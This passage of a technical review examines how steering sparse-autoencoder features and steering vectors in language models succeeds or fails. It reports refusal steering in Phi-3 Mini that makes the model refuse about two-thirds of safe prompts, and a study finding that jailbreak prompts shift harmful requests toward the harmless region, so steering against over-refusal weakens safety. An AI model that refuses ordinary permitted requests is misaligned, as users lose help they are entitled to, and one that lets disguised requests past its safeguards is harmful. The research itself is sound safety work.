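Despite these gaps, the logit lens still seems to be a better guide to a feature's steering effect than the feature's activity. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a search for features that control a model's reasoning strategy, which involves more than single words. Selecting features by the tokens they promote was more precise than selecting them by when they were active, but only 61% of the selected features worked on one model and 52% on the other.

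Steering is not always easier at late layers. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a feature must be steered to reach a fixed behavioural effect. At deep layers in both of their models, the required strength exceeded the maximum they had allowed. The output score would not reflect this, because it always uses the same large steering factor.

### A toy model whose features are known

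Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses, so when steering fails, it is hard to tell whether the SAE found the wrong direction or found the right one and never used it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) avoided this problem by using a toy model whose features were known from the start.

The toy model compresses 32 numbers, most of them zero on any given input, into a vector of only 8 numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original 32:

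h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each of the 32 numbers is a true feature, and its direction is the matching column of W. After training, the model represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10.

Bal trained SAEs on h, each with 128 features, and matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction. By the usual standard, the SAE has recovered a true feature if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Bal then tested each match by checking whether removing the SAE feature when the true feature is present lowers the true feature's output, and whether forcing the SAE feature on when the true feature is absent raises that output.

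Bal compared a good SAE, which keeps 4 features active at a time, with a degraded one that keeps 13. In some matches the SAE feature was never active in hundreds of samples that contained the true feature, so removing it changed nothing:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matched but never active | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Re-run: recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Re-run: recovered but never active | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

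Bal's abstract presents the 17 of 22, or 77%, as a share of features that had met the 0.90 standard. This doesn't fit the degraded SAE's recovery rate of 0.11, or only two or three features out of 22, so most of the 17 were probably poor matches. The results are clearer in the re-run, which controlled randomness more strictly. Recovered features were active when they should have been 20 of 22 times in the good SAE and 15 of 18 times in the degraded one. Removing a recovered feature also usually worked as expected. In the good SAE, the median effect on the target was about 134 times the average effect on other outputs.

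The failures in the re-run were clear-cut. Both failures in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999. They arose because the toy model saved space by storing some pairs of true features, such as features 1 and 8, in opposite directions, and the SAE then used a single decoder direction for each pair.

In a one-dimensional example, true feature 1 points along +1, true feature 8 points along −1, and the SAE feature's decoder direction is +1. When true feature 1 is present, the encoder computes a positive value, so the SAE feature activates. When true feature 8 is present, the encoder computes a negative value, which ReLU sets to zero. The SAE feature therefore never detects true feature 8, but pushing the vector by −1 along the decoder direction still produces it, with an output of ReLU((−1) × (−1)) = 1.

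A sign error in Bal's first steering code made some steerable features appear impossible to steer. Matching ignores the sign of the cosine because a direction and its exact opposite fit equally well, but the sign changes the effect of steering. The code pushed every SAE feature in the positive direction, which for true feature 8 gives ReLU((−1) × (+1)) = 0. A test on a small model with a known negative match exposed the error. With the sign corrected, steering raised true feature 8 about 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs. The ratios for all five opposite pairs in the two SAEs ranged from 143 to 310, among the highest in the audit.

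An activation label written from the SAE feature's top examples would mention only true feature 1. Even if perfectly accurate, the label would mislead someone who pushed the SAE feature below zero to suppress true feature 1, because doing so would produce true feature 8 instead.

The audit covers only part of the problem in language models. The toy model's task is to output its own input, and it uses the same directions to read and to write. It has no later layers that could turn "primary" into "school". The results also come from a single re-run with one random seed. They show that a decoder direction can match a concept almost perfectly while the encoder does not respond to that concept, and that such a direction can still be good for steering.

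Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the standard for a match lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven features was never active on its concept. Steering moved the target concept's tokens about twice as much as those of other concepts, compared with about 38 times as much for the good SAE in the toy model.

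## Effects that differ from one context to another

Steering a feature can have different effects on different prompts, but a label such as "Morocco" mentions no context, so a user will expect the same effect every time. In the Llama audit, turning up the feature with that label changed an answer about North Africa from Algeria to Morocco, but "My day starts" still continued with "in the morning". Steering increased the feature both times, but the rest of the input to the later layers differed because the prompts were different.

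Part of the difference comes from how logits convert to probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7.4. This would raise the probability of "Morocco" from 40% to 83%, but from 0.01% to only about 0.07%, in which case the model would still almost never write it. So even a feature that changed the logits by the same amount everywhere would affect the text more where the concept was already plausible. In practice, the change in the logits also varies from prompt to prompt.

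### Why the same push changes the logits differently

Normalisation is the simplest cause. Before each attention block and each feed-forward block, and again before the final step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the model rescales it to length 1, and steering adds (0, 3):

| Context | Rescaled, without steering | With steering | Rescaled, with steering | Change |
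|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, +0.6) |
| (−4, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−4, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (+0.2, +0.6) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 7) | (0, 1) | none |
| (40, 0) | (1, 0) | (40, 3) | (0.997, 0.075) | (−0.003, +0.075) |

In the first two contexts, the push raises the second number by the same amount but moves the first number in opposite directions. In the third, the vector already points along the push, so rescaling cancels the change. In the fourth, the vector is ten times as long as in the first, and the push changes the second number by about an eighth as much.

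Thresholds in feed-forward blocks also make the effect of steering depend on the prompt. Suppose a neuron in a later layer sets negative inputs to zero, and steering adds 3 to its input. If the input was −5, the output stays at zero. If it was −1, the output rises by 2, and if it was 2, the output rises by 3. A model has many thousands of such neurons, and their distances from their thresholds vary with the prompt.

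Attention lets earlier tokens in the prompt affect the computation at the current one. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors called values, which come from the current token and earlier ones. It sets the weights by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector at each of these tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a change to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs at once.

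Differences in attention weights between contexts may matter less than they seem to. If steering adds the same vector to the values at every token, their attention-weighted average shifts by exactly that vector whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives this derivation, which holds only if one ignores normalisation. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) held the attention weights at their unsteered values while steering refusal, and steering lost only about 9% of its effect on average across three models.

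For a small push of strength α along a decoder direction d, the combined result in context c is approximately:

change in logits ≈ α J_c d

The matrix J_c records how strongly each logit responds to each number in the residual stream in that context. It changes from one context to another, while the direction d stays the same. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) traces unreliable steering to this matrix. Researchers can make the direct effects of features on one another linear for a single prompt by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt, as in work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

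Differences between contexts also limit what the logit lens can predict. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the steered logits into the part that the added vector contributes directly and a remainder produced by everything else. The logit lens covers only the direct part, so it misses how the remainder differs between prompts.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured how the effects of thousands of SAE features vary across contexts in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026). Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes a feature in many contexts and tests whether the logits change in the same way each time.

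For each feature, FEGA takes up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active. In each context, it runs the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction of the residual stream and once from the same reconstruction with the feature set to zero. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference between them comes only from the feature. At the SAE's layer, that difference always lies along the feature's decoder direction. FEGA records the resulting difference in the logits as a vector.

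Dividing each difference by its length leaves a unit vector v that describes which logits changed relative to one another, but not by how much. The main score is the average similarity over all pairs of contexts:

C_ray = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ v_i · v_k, summed over all i ≠ k

Here n is the number of contexts, and the dot product of two unit vectors is their cosine similarity. Three contexts are enough to show how the score behaves:

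- If all three vectors are identical, every pair has a similarity of 1, so C_ray is 1.
- If they are mutually perpendicular, every pair has a similarity of 0, so C_ray is 0.
- If two are identical and the third is their exact opposite, one pair has a similarity of 1 and two pairs have −1, so C_ray is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3.

A feature counts as a directed ray only if its C_ray is at least 0.80, which means that removing it moves the logits in nearly the same direction each time. A user of a steering control would hope for this consistency. FEGA classifies a feature only if it has a measurable effect in at least eight contexts.

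Several patterns of effects can produce a low score, and FEGA tests for them in a fixed order. The effects may lie along one axis but with opposite signs, as in the case that scored −1/3. They may form a few separate clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions. If they spread over many dimensions, FEGA classifies them as diffuse, and if they fit none of these patterns, it leaves the feature's geometry undefined.

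### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effect across contexts to depend on the feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it carries a stable piece of information, such as a connection with Paris, that is relevant in much the same way across prompts. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever content is in the prompt.

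One search for value-like features used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". A learned mask selected SAE features whose values, when replaced with those from a prompt about Tokyo, would change the answer to Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language or continent.

For pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one, the model sees a random sequence of words followed by a target word, then sees the sequence again and must copy the target. In another, called Word Content, a set of trigger words is given a label, and the model must produce that label when the words reappear among unrelated ones. A third uses invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The last is translation from a few examples, which they treat as a hybrid because the model also needs to know the words. They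 kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task and on nearly all of its prompt templates.

They did this for three types of SAE, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and each with about 65,000 features. The ReLU type is the standard design with a penalty on activity. TopK instead keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, and Matryoshka Batch TopK trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The shares below come from their counts and leave out features with too few measurable effects:

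| | Value-like: ReLU | Value-like: TopK | Value-like: Matryoshka | Pointer-like: ReLU | Pointer-like: TopK | Pointer-like: Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features classified | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 135 | 50 | 54 |
| Directed ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| One axis or a few clusters | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
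| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 21.5% | 38.0% | 48.1% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 46.3% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features and 3 of the 239 pointer-like ones qualified as directed rays. (The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task that selected it.) Effects stayed within a few dimensions for 14–36% of value-like features and about 1–2% of pointer-like ones, which is the main difference between the two groups. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature connected with France might favour other countries on one prompt and shift language associations on another.

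The groups differ partly because of how the features were chosen. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require higher logits for different tokens, so a feature that is active in both cases could hardly have one fixed effect on the output. The value-like group is also broad. In the ReLU SAE, the mask selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them are probably only loosely connected with countries. A more carefully chosen set of factual features might have had more consistent effects.

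An effect can be diffuse and still matter a great deal. On Word Content examples that Gemma had answered correctly, Hoang and colleagues removed all nine TopK features selected for that task at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 random draws. None of the nine selected features was a directed ray. Three were diffuse, one had effects within a few dimensions, and five were undefined.

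Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the matched controls in every combination of task and SAE, but the gap was sometimes small. On the copying task with the ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing the controls. Since the test removes a whole group at once, it doesn't show that each feature in the group is necessary.

### How strict the test is, and what it leaves out

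A feature can fail the directed-ray test and still have a useful effect common to all contexts. Suppose each change in the logits consists of two perpendicular parts of equal size. One part is the same in every context and raises words about bridges, while the other is perpendicular to its counterpart in every other context. The similarity between any two contexts is then 0.5, well below 0.80, even though steering raises words about bridges every time. The rarity of directed rays is therefore good evidence that a feature's whole effect is seldom the same across prompts, but weaker evidence that the part named in the label is missing.

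The undefined features failed the directed-ray test along with all the others, so they belong in the total when calculating how rare directed rays are. But they are not known to be diffuse, and they are the largest class in five of the six groups in the table.

All the results come from one layer of one small model and from prompts with a fixed structure. Hoang and colleagues leave open whether larger models or other layers would give the same results. They also look only at the logits for a single token, so a feature whose effects seem inconsistent there could still have a consistent effect a few layers earlier.

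FEGA also removes features, whereas a steering control usually amplifies them. Removal takes away only the activity a feature already has, while steering may add several times the feature's maximum in contexts where it is silent. Steering could therefore have more uniform effects, because a large enough addition outweighs the rest of the vector. In the toy example, adding (0, 300) instead of (0, 3) sends the first two contexts to almost the same point after rescaling, (0.01, 1.00) and (−0.01, 1.00). That may be one reason why the Golden Gate Bridge feature, at ten times its maximum, brought the bridge into conversations on so many subjects. As the addition grows, the later layers also receive less information about the prompt.

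### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Earlier research on steering vectors, which tested addition instead of removal, had found that effects differed greatly between prompts. These vectors come from contrasting examples, not from an SAE. A common method, contrastive activation addition, subtracts averages as Billa did, but between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built steering vectors for 40 sets of two-option questions, with each set about a trait or behaviour such as sycophancy. They steered the chat models Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The question's steerability is the slope of this difference as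 strength rises. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to encourage.

Every behaviour had questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the questions had them. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can look good even when steering has the opposite of its intended effect on many prompts.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training examples so that the desired answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. Even so, one vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, worked better when the desired answer was "B", while a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". Such differences explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. The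 vectors also tended to work less well when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B and tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Steering helped on average with all seven, but lowered the logit difference for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Some of these decreases were tiny, and a lower logit difference doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

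The choice of training prompt made little difference to performance, even though it could change the vector a lot. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Agreement among the individual examples mattered more. Each pair of contrasting answers gives a difference in activity, and steering was stronger and more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model has no single coherent direction for the behaviour. Their analysis compares vectors before steering, whereas C_ray compares effects on the output. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines whether such measurements can predict how reliable a vector will be.

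*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at standard strengths, and that the higher strengths needed to steer them often made the text incoherent or off topic.

Azizi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the wrong-way effects. They look for "sharp directions", along which a small change to the steering vector changes the probability of a target token most abruptly. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the component of a steering vector along these directions accounted for only 1–5% of its squared length. Yet steering with that component alone gave wrong-way results on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. Subtracting it from the vector improved longer generated text in all 25 conditions they tried.

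They argue that J_c amplifies a push along the sharp directions most strongly, and by an amount that varies erratically between inputs. That would explain rates near 50%, since an erratic effect should produce roughly that. It doesn't explain why the component consistently pushed the wrong way, on every input, when they steered refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure, as defined, also compares the target token with its opposite only after steering, so it may count some inputs on which the model already ranked the opposite higher before steering.

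These failure rates may not apply to SAE features. A vector averaged from two-option questions can encode the letter of the answer as well as the behaviour, but SAE features don't come from that kind of average. FEGA provides an indirect check, because a feature whose whole effect reversed in some contexts would fall into its one-axis class, and only 14 of the 10,632 value-like features did. But Tan and Braun measured the difference between only two logits. That difference can change sign while the rest of the vocabulary shifts in an unrelated way, and FEGA has no class for such a partial reversal.

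## Off-target effects of steering a single feature

Even when steering a feature has the effect its label suggests, it can also change other behaviour. When Anthropic amplified a feature for pro-life views in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model chose more anti-abortion answers, as expected. It also chose more anti-immigration answers, an off-target effect that the label did not suggest.

### How one push reaches other behaviour

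One cause of off-target effects is overlap between decoder directions. Khan and colleagues point out that if two directions have a cosine similarity of c, pushing the residual stream by α along one also moves it by about αc along the other. For example, if steering adds 40 along a cat feature's direction, and a dog feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it, the residual stream also moves 12 along the dog direction. That could be more than the dog feature's activation on a text about dogs.

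Superposition makes some overlap between feature directions inevitable, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) concludes from this that erratic steering is not always caused by a badly made vector. But the overlap can be very small. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so adding a steering vector of length 40 moves the residual stream only about 0.6 along an unrelated direction. A few features with directions similar to the steered one probably cause more off-target effects than thousands of dissimilar ones.

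Close neighbours can also make steering easier. Khan and colleagues steered features related to refusal and found that those with many close neighbours needed a smaller push to raise the refusal rate. They suggest that the push also activates neighbours that promote refusal. If so, the features that are easiest to steer may be among the least precise, though they left off-target effects for later work.

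Another cause is that some concepts often occur together in the training data. An SAE with too few features to represent every concept separately tends to mix correlated concepts into one feature, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. Suppose that dogs and leashes have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that leashes appear only with dogs. Dogs appear alone in 30% of inputs and with a leash in 10%, which are the probabilities in one of their toy examples. An SAE with only one feature could use either of these decoder directions:

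| Decoder direction (dogs, leashes) | Squared error on dogs alone | Squared error on dogs with a leash | Average error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| (0.957, 0.290) | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The direction tilted toward "leash" is slightly worse on dogs alone but much better on dogs with a leash, so training favours it. The feature is active exactly when a dog is present, so "dogs" is a perfect label for its activations. But steering it at strength 10 adds 9.6 along the dog direction and 2.9 along the leash direction. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature for one tilts away from the other, and amplifying it suppresses the other concept.

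To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. They then added 64 new features to each and continued training. If an old feature had been mixing in a concept that a new feature then took over, the old feature's decoder direction should shift along the new feature's direction. These shifts were larger than expected by chance in every SAE, but far smaller in the wide ones. Widening an SAE doesn't fully solve the problem, because absorption, which also mixes concepts, gets worse with width.

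Even a decoder direction that represents a single concept can have side effects, because features in later layers respond to it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for small pushes:

change in later feature j ≈ α (g_j · d)

Here d is the decoder direction of the steered feature, and g_j is the gradient of the later feature's activity, the direction to which that feature is most sensitive in the current context. Steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge could affect a later San Francisco feature even if no San Francisco feature at the steered layer overlaps with the bridge feature.

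Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many commonly active features, one to four layers later, changed by more than 0.05. In GPT-2 small, steering features in crowded parts of the decoder space changed more of these later features (correlation 0.47). In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single predictor of the count was the size of a feature's direct effect on the output tokens (correlation 0.46). The main cause seems to differ between models. The count also includes later features that have to change for steering to have its intended effect.

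### Anthropic's test of 29 features

In October 2024, Anthropic tested 29 features from the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with 34 million features. Most had labels about bias, discrimination, neutrality or politics, but a few covered other subjects, such as agreement and Asian food. Anthropic ran every test on every feature, so it could see effects that nobody had predicted from the labels.

Two of the tests measured capabilities, MMLU with multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects and PubMedQA with questions about biomedical research. Anthropic measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender and disability. It also used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration from a collection written by language models.

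Anthropic first varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, and results on PubMedQA were similar. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration steered at ten times the feature's maximum activity, which would be outside this range if the factor here is also a multiple of that maximum, as it is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

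Within the usable range, Anthropic measured how the answers changed as the factor rose from −5 to 5. The changes appear to be in percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a decrease of 25%:

| Feature | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
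| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 (from 32% to 50%) |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 |

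Several of these effects fit the labels well, especially those of the left-wing feature. But the gender feature affected age bias more than gender bias, and the pro-life feature affected answers to questions about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. Anthropic notes that the pro-life feature doesn't appear to be active in contexts about immigration.

The label "Gender bias awareness" might lead a user to turn the feature up to reduce bias, but doing so increased gender bias. Anthropic suggests that amplifying the feature made the model focus more on gender, which BBQ scored as bias. A user can't tell from a label that names a topic which way steering will shift the model's answers.

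The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example that fits this explanation. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, the model gave only one completion, "she answered politely", and then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, well outside the usable range, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

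The immigration feature's full label, given in the appendix, also helps explain its weak effect. The label is about immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is much narrower than the test's general questions about immigration. The feature may also detect this argument in text without making the model argue for it. The contrast between 21.6 and 3.9 therefore reflects both the immigration feature's weak effect and the wide spread of the pro-life feature's effects.

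Amplifying either "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple Perspectives" tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. Raising the factor for "Multiple Perspectives" from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. This didn't change BBQ accuracy, but amplifying the neutrality feature may have lowered it slightly. A user would expect features with these labels to affect many kinds of bias, so breadth alone doesn't make an effect off-target.

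Anthropic estimated the model's answer probabilities from only ten samples per question, and the results are visibly noisy, particularly around a factor of 0. With 319 combinations of 29 features and 11 kinds of bias, a few surprising results could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed its interpretation of the question as well as its answer. The study covered a tiny share of the features in the SAE and used only multiple-choice tests, so its results may not hold for other features or for ordinary conversation.

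### Side effects of ordinary prompts

Durmus and colleagues also tried changing the model's answers with prompts instead of steering. They wrote five prompts for each topic, each giving the model a position, from strong support for abortion rights or immigration to strong opposition. They then tested each prompt on both topics:

| Position in the prompt | Abortion prompt: anti-abortion answers | Abortion prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-abortion answers |
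|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 13.05% | 40.85% | 6.4% | 38.7% |
| General support | 12.8% | 16.3% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| Mixed or balanced | 46.5% | 34.2% | 24.2% | 50.65% |
| General opposition or caution | 83.0% | 51.45% | 51.9% | 51.85% |
| Strong opposition | 68.05% | 48.45% | 55.2% | 51.0% |

Changing the abortion prompt from general support to general opposition raised anti-immigration answers by 35 points, although neither prompt mentioned immigration. Steering the pro-life feature raised them by less, 21.6 points. The side effects of prompting were also somewhat erratic, since the prompt for strong support of abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the prompt for general support.

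Durmus and colleagues say the comparison between prompting and steering is not clear-cut. One complication is that a prompt telling the model to oppose abortion describes a kind of person, and the model may infer that such a person also opposes immigration. Still, the prompts changed the answers without an SAE, so the model evidently connects the two topics by itself. A badly separated feature is not needed to explain why changing the model's answers on one topic also changes its answers on the other.

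### Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

Anthropic's capability scores held up within the usable range, but steering can lower such scores even when it achieves its purpose. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse dangerous requests more often. They chose a feature without relying on labels. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, clamped candidate features at 12, and measured the refusal rate on 250 other prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

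They then compared two clamping values with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to consider safety:

| | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% | 69.50% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% | 18.10% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% | 29.36% |
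| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 68.00% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% | 67.20% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 83.50% |

Clamping the feature made the model much safer on single prompts, but at a clamp value of 12 the model also refused about two-thirds of the safe prompts. This over-refusal is a serious drawback, though a label such as "refusal" is a reason to expect it. Clamping also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, from 82.5% to 35.56%, which could not be expected from the label.

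O'Brien and colleagues found that steering lowered the model's accuracy in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and that the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. They found no refusals among its answers, so the drop looks more like the result of a general disturbance than of increased caution.

To find out whether safety features were especially harmful, O'Brien and colleagues also steered a feature for Western philosophy. It could reduce accuracy even more than the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off as Phi-3 Mini. Clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised the refusal rate on unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.81% to 79.97%, but lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.95% to 59.09%.

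The damage in Phi-3 Mini grew rapidly as steering strength rose from 10 to 12, so much of it depends on strength. But even at 10, where O'Brien and colleagues saw the best balance, GSM8K accuracy fell by more than 12 points.

### Off-target changes in X-ray reports

Benchmark scores show that steering has caused a problem but not how it changed the text. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) compared steered and unsteered text from MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Because these reports cover such a narrow subject, they could check everything else in a report as well as the steered concept.

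Bouzid and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer and had GPT-4o label them. Only 288 labels scored above 0.75 on a test of how well they predicted their features' activity. The researchers chose a set of features with good labels and steered each one at strengths of 10 and −10 on 7,906 X-ray studies. A language model then compared each steered report with the unsteered one and scored on-target and off-target changes separately from 0 to 1. Only scores above 0.1 counted as changes.

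Overall, steering produced more off-target changes than on-target ones. No feature produced on-target changes alone in more than 11.3% of reports, and in about 35% of cases across all features nothing changed. For at least three features, more than half of the reports contained off-target changes, although steering had almost no on-target effect. These features already had accurate activation labels, so improving those labels would not have prevented the problem.

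In one successful case, the steered feature was for findings described without comparison to earlier images. Steering it removed the comparisons and left the rest of the report nearly intact. Steering a feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) had both an intended and an off-target effect. The original report said that there was no effusion and that a patch in the left lung might be an infection. The steered report added a small left effusion, but it also changed the possible explanation for the patch from infection to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

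In the strangest example, the steered feature was labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery". The steered report added a small pneumothorax (air around the lung), a second pleural effusion and a reference to tips in the oesophagus, but didn't mention a telephone call. Invented findings like these could be dangerous in a hospital.

The scoring probably exaggerates the off-target effects somewhat. If the original report said only that nothing significant had changed, and the steered one described the lungs in detail, the judge counted the extra detail as a large off-target change. The scoring could also underestimate success, since adding an effusion to a report that already mentions one should change nothing. But neither scoring flaw explains the invented pneumothorax.

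### Three kinds of specificity

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still behave worse on something closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore separate three kinds of specificity, the property of changing only what one intends to change:

- General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
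- Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it still preserves that related behaviour when the inputs change, for instance when someone tries to trick the model.

They measure each by subtracting the unsteered model's score from the steered model's, so a negative result means that steering caused harm.

Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce over-refusal in four chat models, using five kinds of steering vector. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make it answer that request but still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The study left out SAE features because earlier work had found them less effective, so its results show what can go wrong with steering in general, but not how often it goes wrong with SAE features.

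All five methods included a step meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Safety here is one minus the harmfulness score that a separate model gave to the answers. For the jailbreak test, Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The ranges cover the five methods, with the unsteered scores in brackets:

| Model | Answers to harmless requests it tended to refuse | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
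|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.04 to +0.10 (0.84) | −0.10 to +0.01 (0.97) | −0.30 to −0.19 (0.55) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.04 to +0.10 (0.84) | −0.03 to +0.05 (0.88) | −0.18 to −0.05 (0.60) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.16 to +0.32 (0.68) | −0.08 to +0.01 (0.95) | −0.15 to −0.08 (0.92) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.09 to +0.18 (0.63) | +0.04 (0.92) | −0.16 to −0.10 (0.60) |

The methods mostly preserved general abilities, but one cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33. Safety on plain harmful requests also changed little in most cases, but under jailbreaks every method made every model less safe. The method that most increased Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness also reduced its safety under jailbreaks the most, from 0.55 to 0.25.

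Goyal and Daumé looked at the models' activity to find out why. Disguising a harmful request, as a jailbreak does, moved the activity towards the region of harmless requests. The steering vector made the models more willing to answer requests in that region, including the disguised ones. Someone who tested only benchmarks and plain harmful requests would have concluded that steering was safe.

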